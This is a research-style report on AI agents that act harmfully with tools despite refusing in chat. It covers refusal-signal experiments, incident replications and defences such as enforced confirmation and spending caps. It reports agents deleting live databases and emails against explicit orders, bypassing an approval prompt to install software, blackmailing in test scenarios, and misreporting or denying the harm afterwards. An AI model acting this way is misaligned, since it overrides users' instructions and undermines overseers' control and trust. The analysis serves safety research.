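In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested chat and tool use in separate runs, which avoided the problem of a refusal that comes after a lookup. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in sets of three. Each set makes the same underlying request in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools available plus added pressure in the wording. Half of the sets are harmful, which gives 384 harmful sets for each model. For the sets in which the model refused in chat, the researchers counted how often it made an unsafe call when it had tools.

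| Model | Refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Of those, unsafe call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat and then made unsafe tool calls on about 150 of those 289. The study's highest figure, 66 per cent, applies only to Qwen under pressure. Pressure made little or no difference to the other models, so the gap between chat and actions does not depend on it. A model's refusal rate in chat did not reliably predict its behaviour with tools. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but their rates of unsafe tool calls differed by a factor of two.

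Command R called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, but this is less reassuring than it looks because every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40 per cent of benign requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama.

The chat prompts never mention tools, whereas the tool prompts name specific ones, so the comparison changes the wording as well as the model's abilities. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may come from a request that sounds more like routine office work. They also generated the tool calls without carrying them out, and used openly available models, most of them small, which differ from those behind ChatGPT or Claude. A cautious system prompt again helped every model, reducing Gemma's figure from 25 to 3 per cent but Qwen's only from 63 to 39.

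### The refusal signal inside the model

Because these models are openly available, the researchers could also examine their internal workings. While a model processes a prompt, its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Gupta and colleagues averaged these points separately for harmful and harmless chat requests, then took the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. Earlier work had found that a single direction of this kind largely controls refusal in chat models. They used how far a new prompt's state lies along that direction as a measure of the refusal signal.

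In four of the five models, all except Llama, the signal was weaker when tools were available than when the model received the matching request in chat. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call fairly well. When one unsafe run and one safe run are picked at random, the unsafe run has the weaker signal 76 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

A prediction doesn't establish a cause, so the researchers restored the signal. If *x* is the model's state with tools, *r* is the refusal direction with length one, and *a* is the strength of the signal, they replaced *x* with

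*x* + (*a*<sub>chat</sub> − *a*<sub>tools</sub>) *r*

This sets the signal to its strength in the chat version and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The change reversed 13 per cent of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20 per cent in Mistral, 24 per cent in Qwen and 34 per cent in Command R. If the weaker signal were the whole problem, it should have reversed all of them. The figure for Gemma was 90 per cent, but Gemma had made only about 40 unsafe calls.

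Where the intervention worked, it mostly stopped the model from calling a tool at all. Of the calls the models still made, 80 to 96 per cent were unsafe, so the signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. Strengthening the signal further is not practical, because in Mistral and Llama a setting strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed almost nine in ten legitimate ones.

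The direction may also not represent refusal in every model. When the researchers deleted it, Command R, Mistral and Llama refused fewer harmful chat requests, as expected, but Qwen's refusals rose from 78 to 94 per cent and Gemma's from 66 to 100, so the direction does not simply cause refusal in those two models. The experiment is good evidence that tools change the internal state associated with refusal, but it does not explain most of the unsafe calls.

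### Refusing and fetching in the same turn

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied a simpler decision, whether to open a web page. They gave seven openly available models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page and a tool that could read it. Mistral-7B used the tool on 8 per cent of the requests, the lowest share, and Mistral-Nemo-12B used it on 90 per cent, the highest. In 33.6 per cent of all tool calls on harmful requests, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

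A model that refuses in the same turn as its call has not yet seen the page, so it can't have changed its mind after reading it. This makes the result easier to interpret than the comparable one from Cartagena and Teixeira. However, about two-thirds of the calls came with no refusal. In those cases the model went along with the request, so its words and actions did not conflict.

One can't use these three percentages to rank the models or studies, because each is a share of something different. The 33.6 per cent is a share of harmful calls, the 79.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 is a share of written refusals, and the 66 per cent for Qwen is a share of requests it had refused in a separate chat.

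Reading a public page also does very little harm in itself, unlike a payment. Nawal and colleagues mainly measured the harm in the answer that followed, and they did not test tools that send messages or spend money. Mistral-7B failed in the opposite way. It rarely opened the page, but when it did not, it gave a harmful answer from memory in 64.5 per cent of cases.

### Training on words that changed actions

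Models open a page less readily for a harmful purpose than for a harmless one, so safety training has some effect on tool calls. When Nawal and colleagues asked for a summary of the same pages, their seven models used the tool 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, opened the page for 93 to 99 per cent of the harmless requests but only 21 to 44 per cent of the harmful ones. Further tests varied the topic and the task of a request separately, and the task made more than twice as much difference, which shows that these models were responding, however imperfectly, to what the user wanted.

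The same researchers then tested transfer directly by training each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges. None of these examples involved a tool. In three models, this training greatly reduced the share of new harmful requests on which the model opened the page, by 19.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 61.5 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. All three still opened the page for at least 94.9 per cent of harmless requests.

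The other four results are harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also fewer legitimate ones, Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool for harmless requests. The researchers trained each model only once, with a single recipe, and describe the experiment as a pilot. The experiment is enough to disprove the claim that refusals learned in text never carry over to actions, but it gives no reason to rely on them doing so.

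In Anthropic's experiments, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a goal, some tools and a fictional dilemma in which serious misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer, would help it achieve the goal. Averaged over three such scenarios, the model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Training it on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

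They then tried conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. These conversations involved no tools and did not tempt Claude itself, yet a small set of them worked as well as a set of dilemmas 28 times larger. The post's introduction gives the resulting rate as zero, but its later figures imply about 1 per cent.

The most efficient training for behaviour with tools was therefore a set of chats, which counts against the idea that chat training is itself the problem. The content of the chats mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and without that step the rate was 19 per cent, barely below where it started. The model's scores also improved faster when the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to their usual harmful chat requests, even though the tools were of no use for those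 requests.

The post describes one company's tests of its own models and warns that good scores on them do not guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere. Blackmail is also much easier to recognise as wrong than an unapproved grocery order.

The experiments therefore support the second premise if "reliably" is read strictly. Refusals and good judgement learned in chat do carry over to a model's actions, but how far depends on the model, its system prompt and what it was taught in its training conversations.

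### Eggs and thank-you notes give a model nothing to refuse

The three studies of refusals all begin with a request that the model should decline. But Fowler asked Operator to find cheap eggs, and Binksmith asked the Village's agents to be kind to people, both of which a chatbot should help with. Even if an agent's refusals carried over perfectly from chat to tools, it would have had no reason to refuse either request, so it could still have bought the eggs and written to Pike. This is the main objection to treating the incidents as cases of the gap between refusals in chat and in actions.

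Other research suggests that harmful requests are not the most common cause of trouble. According to *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), existing tests of tool safety rely on inputs crafted by an attacker and overlook agents that exceed their authority on innocent tasks. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authority in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6 per cent of runs with planted malicious instructions. Most of the incidents Wang and colleagues catalogued that caused real-world harm also involved no attacker.

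Several of the best-known cases involved safeguards that applied beyond chat, or models whose safety training went beyond chat. Operator skipped a confirmation step meant to safeguard actions, and Google-Agent opens disallowed pages because Google's policy is to do so. The Village's note to Pike came from Claude Opus 4.5 and Bird's agent ran on Opus 4.6, both of which Anthropic trained after extending its safety training beyond chat. The attack on Scott Shambaugh best fits the premise that refusals learned in chat don't carry over to actions, because its wording was objectionable in itself.

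A defender of the argument could reply that, besides refusals, a model learns in chat to consider other people's interests, and that this lesson may not carry over to actions. If Bird had asked a chatbot whether he should cancel a stranger's reservation to move up a waiting list, it would very probably have advised against it, yet his agent made the cancellation. This is a reasonable extension of the premise, and Anthropic's test comes closest to it, because nobody in the fictional dilemmas asks the model for blackmail. But the reply applies only where the model would have recognised the act as wrong in conversation. It does not explain the thank-you notes, which several agents treated as kindnesses in both their words and their actions.

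A failure of training also has to be distinguished from a failure to keep to an instruction. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a university laboratory whose agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent was ordered to stand down from installing a software tool, and it acknowledged the order in writing. Six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded it a discussion of the same tool and said "continué", meaning that it should keep talking. The agent treated this as approval and installed 107 components.

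As in the laboratory studies, the agent had written one thing and done another. But its written promise came from an order given that day. Safety training had not taught it to regard the tool as dangerous, so even a chatbot that reliably refuses harmful requests would not have objected to installing it.

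## Why agents go wrong when nobody is attacking them

Agents can do damage while carrying out harmless requests, which a failure to refuse can't explain. News reports usually blame causes such as a careless model, too much access or a misunderstood task, but reporters can rarely test these explanations. Wang and colleagues, who compiled the ROGUE-AI catalogue, rebuilt 96 of its incidents as experiments to test whether the reported cause produces the harm. Where they could identify why a model took the harmful step, it was usually because the task called for it or the model had not recognised the danger.

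### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Their main example is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds apps from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

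The deletion meets the second test for misbehaviour, a breach of an explicit instruction. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* described a file of standing instructions that required the agent to get permission before any change. The lasting damage was modest. Lemkin restored the data, although the agent had told him he could not. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin said that the records were real but the app was only a demonstration, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

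One explanation is that the model disobeyed an order. Another is that Replit used a single database for previewing, testing and running the app, so a routine step in development could destroy live records. SaaStr called this the biggest issue and admitted that nobody there had suspected it. Replit responded by separating the databases and building a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

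The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database looked empty. An explanation written after the event, in reply to an upset user, is poor evidence of why a model acted.

### The same task with and without the hazard

Wang and colleagues treat a report like this as a claim that an agent doing a certain task took a step, which caused harm because of a hazard in its environment. A hazard is a feature that makes an ordinary step harmful. In the Replit case, the hazard is the database that the app's tests share with the live site.

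In the researchers' version, a coding agent works offline on invented data. Its system prompt declares a code freeze, and the user reports that the search for executives in a demo app is broken. The project's README file says that preview, testing and production share one database. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that repairs the search and then runs the tests, as most programmers would, erases 1,206 live records. In the matched control, the only difference is that the tests use a temporary database.

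After each session, a program checks the database to see whether the records survived. The agent's own report doesn't count, which matters because Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models in the study, omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

The effect of the hazard on a model is the difference between two harm rates:

effect = Pr(harm, with the hazard) − Pr(harm, without the hazard)

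Across all replications, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard (17.9 per cent) and in 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2 per cent). The hazards therefore raised its harm rate by 17.7 percentage points.

The harm rate in the controls was almost bound to be near zero. Before testing any model, the researchers ran a deliberately reckless program through the controls and required it to cause no harm. If the tests can't reach the live database, even a careless agent can't erase it by running them. The controls confirm that the harm comes from the hazard and not from a flaw in the set-up, but the informative figure is how often a model takes the harmful step when the hazard is present.

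In the Replit replication, the models erased the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna never erased them in 66 sessions, so the other models probably erased them in more than half of theirs. A shared database can evidently lead to such a loss without any panic. But Lemkin's loss may have happened differently, because according to heise online his agent said it had run a database command called db:push and did not mention the tests.

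### How often the models repeated the harm

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications and ran five recent models three times in each version. The models caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with a hazard, compared with at most 1 per cent of control sessions. The table shows the harm rates with the hazard present, for all the replications and for some groups of them.

| Replications | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
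|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All (108)** | 19% | 33% | 31% | 18% | 25% |
| **No attacker (48)** | 26% | 29% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| **Attacker (60)** | 13% | 37% | 32% | 16% | 26% |
| **Untrusted instructions, such as prompt injection (43)** | 0% | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% |
| **Unchecked authority (19)** | 29% | 43% | 44% | 32% | 43% |
| **Broken instruction (8)** | 23% | 30% | 23% | 0% | 0% |

The group closest to the case of Fowler's eggs is unchecked authority, in which the agent does roughly what the user asked but takes a high-impact step that people would normally confirm first. All five models failed more often in this group than in the one that covers prompt injection.

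The paper also reports that every model caused more harm without an attacker than under prompt injection, although for DeepSeek the gap was only one percentage point. However, when an attacker had supplied a malicious tool or package, the models caused harm in 49 to 73 per cent of sessions. Mainly for that reason, three of the five models did worse overall with an attacker than without one.

The researchers designed each replication so that a normal way of doing the task leads to the hazard, and most errands probably contain nothing comparable. These rates therefore do not measure how often agents cause harm in daily use. That also depends on how often agents meet such hazards, which the study did not measure.

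Differences between replications explained 75 per cent of the variance in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2 per cent. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. Replacing one of these models with another would therefore prevent much less harm than removing the hazards. But all five models are recent, and the choice of model matters more across a wider range of models. When the researchers ran those 51 replications unchanged on older or weaker models, 23 of the replications produced the harm.

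Those weaker models also contribute to the paper's headline claim of reproducing the reported harm in 89 per cent of its replications. In the main runs, the five recent models produced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53 per cent. Another 39 produced it only with a weaker model or after a revision, such as giving the agent more turns, and the remaining 12 never did.

A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12 per cent of sessions with a hazard, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for the other five on the same replications. This comparison covers only 63 of the 108 replications. Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30, which are unlikely to be a random selection, and a set-up error removed another 15. The margin of error for the 12 per cent figure runs from 9 to 18 per cent, so Sonnet 5.5 may be no better than the best of the others. Sonnet 5.5 also built the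 replications, and a model might be unusually good at handling hazards it designed itself.

Three sessions per model are too few to say much about any one replication. If a model makes a mistake one time in five, three sessions will miss it about half the time, since 0.8<sup>3</sup> is 0.51. The researchers therefore ran GPT-5.6-luna 30 more times on 15 replications, and none switched between causing harm and causing none. In a harder check, another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were close, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old, but the two sets agreed on whether an incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. The averages are therefore more reliable than the result for any single incident.

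### Wallets, shops and a parks website

Most of the replications the paper describes in detail involve code, but some resemble everyday errands. Ten use a simulated wallet, shop or broker, and any transfer, order or purchase beyond what the user authorised counts as harm. One uses an amount in the wrong unit to recreate the LOBSTAR transfer, in which an agent gave a stranger all its tokens. GPT-5.6-luna made no such transfer in 60 repeated sessions, and only Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much weaker model, repeated the mistake.

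Recent models may no longer make this mistake, or a unit error may not have caused the original transfer. Pash blamed a memory reset, and an agent with no record of its balance could give everything away even if it reads units correctly.

In another replication, a browser agent buys from a look-alike shop. This case involves a fraudster, so it is further from ordinary misbehaviour. Two of the shopping replications accounted for most of the harm in the study's controls. Their agents sometimes caused harm even when the supposed cause was absent, so these two are weak tests of what went wrong.

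In the replication most relevant to robots.txt, which concerns a website about parks, GPT-5.6-luna read data outside its task in all 33 of its sessions and in none of 60 control sessions. The site had a robots.txt file, which the researchers used in a separate test of a defence. The paper does not report that the model read the file before fetching the data, so this is evidence that the model exceeded its task, not that it knowingly disregarded an owner's request.

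A saved login had a similar effect. In September 2026 the Australian government began investigating an OpenAI agent's access to government health portals, including Medicare statistics. In the replication, the browser still had a saved login for the portal, and the five models used it to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. They never did so in 30 control sessions.

The paper names no replication of Fowler's eggs or the AI Village's emails. The closest named replication to an unwanted post is one in which an agent edits a wiki without approval, which GPT-5.6-luna did in 12 of 30 repeated sessions. In another replication, where an assistant can repeatedly query a booking service, the same model caused no harm in 30 sessions.

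The researchers also tested when agents start writing to others unprompted, by recreating the first stage of the July attack on Hugging Face. That attack began in a laboratory evaluation, but an open channel mattered there, as it did in the Village. Seventy agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 each received a task and a configuration that included a line listing a message board. Half lacked the key they needed to finish the task, and 11 of those 35 posted requests for it. When the same line instead listed a read-only copy of some data, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

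In other runs, a rule forbade the agents to message one another, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted to the board anyway. Those runs also included a sentence about scoring, so the two results can't be compared to measure the rule's effect. The Village's agents, by contrast, stopped emailing strangers as soon as Binksmith told them to, possibly because they could pursue their goal in other ways, while an agent without its key could not finish.

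### What the models had missed

To find out why a model takes the harmful step, Wang and colleagues went back to 208 harmful sessions and stopped each one just before that step. The same model then chose its next action five times with nothing changed and five times under each of several edits. One edit removed the request for the step or the pressure to take it. Others added a warning about the hazard, repeated a rule in the user's message, or deleted text written by a third party. An edit counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not.

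| Number of harmful sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Examined** | 34 | 49 | 49 | 34 | 42 | 208 |
| **The task asked for the step** | 15 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 17 | 63 |
| **The agent never saw the hazard** | 15 | 0 | 15 | 16 | 7 | 53 |
| **The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway** | 2 | 22 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 42 |

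At least one edit revealed a cause in 118 of the 208 sessions. In 94 of those, the task had called for the harmful step, the agent had not noticed the hazard, or both. The first cause covers tasks whose wording or urgency led directly to the harmful action. Bird's question about moving up the gym's waiting list was partly an example, since cancelling a reservation was the quickest way to move up.

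An incident with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's files, illustrates the second cause. A Mac can move documents to Apple's iCloud storage and leave empty placeholders behind. An agent reorganising those documents apparently mistook the placeholders for the files, copied them, and deleted the originals. The request was proper, and the agent was doing the job it had been given.

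In many of these cases, it is more accurate to say that the agent did not understand what it had read than that it "never saw" the hazard. A model acting as judge read 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, a tool had already returned evidence of the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero. The agents quoted that evidence in 15 sessions, but they never identified it as a danger before acting.

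The third cause is more worrying, because an agent that acts despite a warning needs more than better information. But the test can't establish everything this label implies. The label applies when a model kept choosing the harmful step and no edit counted as halving the harm, not even a warning placed directly before the step. To count, an edit had to lower the harm so far that the margins of error before and after did not overlap. With five repeats on each side, only a fall from five harmful choices to none meets that standard, so a warning that cut them from five to one would have failed. The figure of 42 sessions is therefore probably too high, and the 118 with an identified cause too low. It is still striking that 37 of the 42 came from two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

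Chance accounts for little of the harm. The model repeated the harmful choice fewer than three times out of five in only 14 sessions. Another 34 sessions fit none of the study's explanations.

### Why a warning worked better than a rule

The researchers also changed one element of the environment or task and reran whole sessions. For each model, they used the 7 to 11 replications it had failed most consistently. The ranges in the table run from the best of the five models to the worst.

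| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| A safe way to do the task exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67–100% |
| The user's message restates the rule | 67–80% |
| A note after each tool output gives the fact behind the hazard | 58–82% |
| The task names the safe way | 17–60% |
| A note after each tool output gives the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

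In the Replit replication, the most effective note told the agent that the tests drop the production database. The restated rule probably did less because a rule against changes helps only if the model identifies its next step as a change, and running tests to check a repair doesn't look like altering a database. If a note mentions only the shared database, the model must still infer what the tests will do to it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, adding the consequence reduced harm from 58 per cent of sessions to 1 in 40.

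The results for the rule and the warning are not quite comparable, because the researchers could restate a rule only in replications that had one. In the tests that repeated a single step, restating the rule halved the harm in 32 of the 208 sessions, 13 of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Pressure affected the two OpenAI models most. Removing it from the task lowered GPT-5.6-sol's harm rate to 16 per cent. Users can easily add this kind of pressure, for example by mentioning a deadline, and may not expect it to affect how carefully the agent works.

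The warnings are more useful as evidence about causes than as a practical remedy. The researchers wrote them knowing how each incident had ended, whereas Lemkin did not know that his databases were shared. Anyone who knows enough to warn that "the tests drop the production database" could separate the databases instead.

### The same incidents in Codex and Claude Code

All these results come from simulations, in which a simple harness lets the model take one action per turn. A commercial product has its own system prompt, tools and rules for stopping, any of which might prevent the harm. The researchers therefore ran ten of their replications of destructive actions in two coding products, OpenAI's Codex CLI (with GPT-5.6-sol) and Anthropic's Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6).

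Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions. All six failures involved the iCloud placeholders, which both products deleted every time. The other nine replications produced no harm in 54 sessions. In the Replit replication, both products stopped to ask for permission even though the researchers had turned off the usual prompts for user approval.

This is reassuring about those nine incidents, but it doesn't suggest that the simple harness exaggerated the danger. The same two models rarely repeated the incidents there either, causing harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions on the same ten replications. The researchers did not run the shopping, payment or email replications in a commercial product, so it is unknown whether a product like Operator or Instinct would do better than the simulation.

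### An instruction lost in a long inbox

Some failures depend on how long an agent has been working, so short simulated sessions may miss them. The best-known example happened to Summer Yue, who was director of alignment and safety research at Meta, according to Fortune (2026). In February 2026 she asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails in bulk.

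Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts along with a description of her screenshot. One of the agent's commands carried the comment "Nuclear option", and another was meant to keep looping until everything old was gone. At 6 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut the agent down there.

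Yue attributed the deletions to context compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. Her instruction to wait was one sentence near the beginning, followed by the contents of a very large inbox. If the summary included the task of clearing old email but left out that instruction, the model would have continued without waiting.

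The same routine had worked for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, but that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so she had not seen how the agent would behave after it. When someone asked whether she had been testing the agent or had made a rookie mistake, she replied "Rookie mistake tbh" and said she had become overconfident, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her answer places too little blame on the software. A user can't be expected to know that an instruction may be lost once the agent has read enough email, and OpenClaw's developers could have kept such instructions from being summarised.

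Compaction also can't be the whole explanation, because Yue sent her orders to stop after the deletions had begun. The harness may have held them until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and carried on. The published accounts don't establish which happened. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

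Gizmodo reported that the agent later said it remembered her order and had violated it. If that was accurate, the order had not been lost. But the agent wrote this after she confronted it, when her complaint was in the conversation, so it could have described the rule even if it had no access to it earlier.

Accounts also differ on the damage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, while Wang and colleagues put the number deleted at more than 200. In their replication, GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 30 repeated sessions after compaction. So losing an instruction in this way does not always lead a model to act against it, and Yue's explanation remains plausible but unconfirmed.

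### From a forwarded article to an administrator command

An agent can also act against an instruction that is still available to it. The university laboratory's agent that installed 107 components had acknowledged an order to stand down. Cuadros and Maiga reconstructed this episode from its logs, so it is much better documented than Yue's.

The agent had recommended "immediate installation" of the tool when the head of the laboratory first mentioned it. A second agent, which reviewed the first one's work, objected that nobody had examined the security risks, and he agreed to wait. He later forwarded the social media thread, which was written for human developers. When he asked for the day's insights, the first agent replied that the laboratory's systems were brittle and that the tool was the solution. After he answered "continué", it wrote that it would install the tool "with your approval"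 and began installing it in the same turn.

The first attempt stopped at a prompt that required human input. The agent reran the command with an option that skips the prompt, which installed the components and overwrote the list of the laboratory's 17 existing skills. It then installed a program system-wide, tried to set up access to an outside account, and tried a command that needed administrator rights, which the computer blocked. The head of the laboratory noticed twelve minutes after the thread arrived and told the agent to stop, which it did.

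At each obstacle, the agent looked for a way past it and never asked whether it should be installing anything. Its written guidelines included conflicting instructions to ask first about anything uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking", and none mentioned installing software. Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the thread led the agent to give more weight to the general encouragement to solve problems than to the specific order to stand down. They call the wider pattern ambient persuasion, in which an agent reads ordinary content and then takes an action, with no instruction to do so from the user or in the content.

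The two researchers call this a hypothesis. The agent had favoured the tool before it read the thread, had almost unlimited access to the computer, and received a reply that it could have mistaken for consent. Any of these might have been enough to cause the incident. The agent had worked for about two weeks with the same access and no comparable incident, but that is a short record. One of the researchers also built and ran the system and took part in the conversation.

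The agent's own accounts don't resolve the question. It first reported that an installation had failed because a program was missing. When the head of the laboratory questioned it later, it described the same events as a breach of its orders and blamed the persuasive article. The second account is more candid, but the questions may have shaped it.

Cuadros and Maiga propose an experiment that would vary only the content an agent reads. Wang and colleagues did something close to this by editing harmful sessions. In 21 of their 208 sessions, deleting text written by a third party at least halved the harm, even though no attacker was involved. Ten of those 21 sessions came from GPT-5.6-luna and none from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Ordinary text can therefore lead some models to take harmful steps, but the experiment did not identify it as a cause in the other 187 sessions.

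## Approval steps, spending limits and other checks outside the conversation

A written rule or warning helps only if the model follows it. Other checks don't depend on the model's judgement, because ordinary code in the harness, at a bank or on a shop's server allows or blocks the action. For everyday agents, the main ones are confirmation steps, spending caps, credentials with limited permissions and tracking where data came from.

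### Which incidents the checks would have stopped

A confirmation step is independent of the model only if the harness intercepts the action, for example by stopping every call to a payment tool. When Operator bought Fowler's eggs, whether it requested confirmation apparently depended on the model. A step enforced by the harness would have stopped that purchase and the email from Katie Jacobs Stanton's account. It would not have helped Matt Smith, who approved an order without noticing that it included 72 eggs.

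Approval also depends on what the person can see. In the replication of the Replit incident, the harmful step is running the app's tests. A user asked to approve "run the tests" would probably agree unless they were also told that the tests erase the live database.

A spending cap limits the loss when nobody is watching. The agent scanning the DN42 network ran up about $270 an hour, so a $100 cap would have stopped it after about 22 minutes. Caps are less useful against small purchases, since any limit high enough for a week's groceries also lets an agent spend $31 on eggs. A limit on each payment needs to be combined with a limit on the total, because an agent allowed to spend $40 at a time can spend $1,200 in a month by making one purchase a day. The cap also needs to count everything the agent can spend, including store credit, which apparently paid for Annica Benning's bikini.

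Narrow credentials give an agent only the access its task needs. Stanton's assistant, for example, could have been allowed to read and draft emails but not send them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who compiled the Carnegie Mellon taxonomy, describe a coding agent doing a routine task for a company called PocketOS. The agent used an access token that was meant for managing web domains but also allowed destructive changes to the live system. It deleted the company's database and backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching to stop it. A token that covered only domains would have prevented the deletion.

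Data-flow tracking labels each piece of data with its source and keeps the label when the agent copies the data into a later tool call. The harness can then apply rules based on the labels, such as allowing emails only to addresses the user supplied. The AI Village's agent found Rob Pike's address in a code archive, so this rule would have blocked its thank-you note to him. It would also have blocked most of the other notes, which the organisers had in effect authorised. Tracking does little to prevent unapproved purchases, because the login, address and card usually come from the user.

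The table applies the four checks to eight incidents. Its entries are judgements based on the published accounts.

| Incident | Enforced confirmation | Spending cap | Narrow credentials | Data-flow tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fowler's eggs** | Yes | Only below $31.43 | Yes, a login without a saved card | No |
| **Benning's swimsuit** | Yes, if it covers store credit | Only if it counts store credit | Yes, a login that can't check out | No |
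| **Smith's 72 eggs** | No, he approved the order | Only if the eggs took the total over it | No | No |
| **The DN42 scan** | Only if the request gave the likely cost | Yes | Yes, a key for a few small machines | No |
| **The LOBSTAR transfer** | Yes, if someone was there to answer | Yes | Yes, a wallet with a small balance | No |
| **Stanton's email** | Yes | Does not apply | Yes, no permission to send | Unclear, as the recipient is unknown |
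| **The note to Pike** | Yes, if a person checked the recipient | Does not apply | Yes, an account that can only reply | Yes |
| **The gym cancellation** | Yes | Does not apply | Yes, access only to the user's own bookings | No |

The gym's software could have applied the narrow credential in the last row. If its server had checked who held the reservation, Andrew Bird's agent could not have cancelled a stranger's place, regardless of the model's output.

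### The defences in the replications

Wang, Alam and colleagues tested such checks on 62 of the 108 incident replications in their ROGUE-AI project. They took most of the defences from the incident reports or from the vendors' fixes. The table gives the number of sessions in which each model still caused harm.

| Defence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
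|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirmation by a simulated user** | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| **Data-flow tracking** | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 33 |
| **Tool-layer checks** | 7 of 144 | 5 of 144 | 5 of 144 | 3 of 144 | 6 of 154 |
| **Instructions or labels** | 2 of 39 | 10 of 39 | 11 of 39 | 0 of 39 | 3 of 42 |

Tool-layer checks include spending caps, narrow credentials and lists of permitted or forbidden actions. With these checks, harm still occurred in 2 to 5 per cent of sessions. Instructions and labels include a rule in the system prompt, marks that set off untrusted text, and a second language model that monitors the agent's actions. These measures still rely on a model's judgement, and with them harm occurred in more than a quarter of sessions for DeepSeek and Gemini. Checks that recognise a forbidden action by its form were weaker than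 the table suggests, because the same action can often take another form.

The zero harm rates with confirmation are not fully conclusive. A model that caused no harm in 27 sessions could still have a true harm rate of up to about 12 per cent. Nearly half of the replications caused no harm even without a defence, so some of the zeros may not be due to the confirmation step.

The simulated user also approved only what the task had asked for, and never got tired or clicked through a request without reading it. The result is good evidence that agents did not get past an enforced confirmation step, but it doesn't measure how often a real person would have approved the wrong thing.

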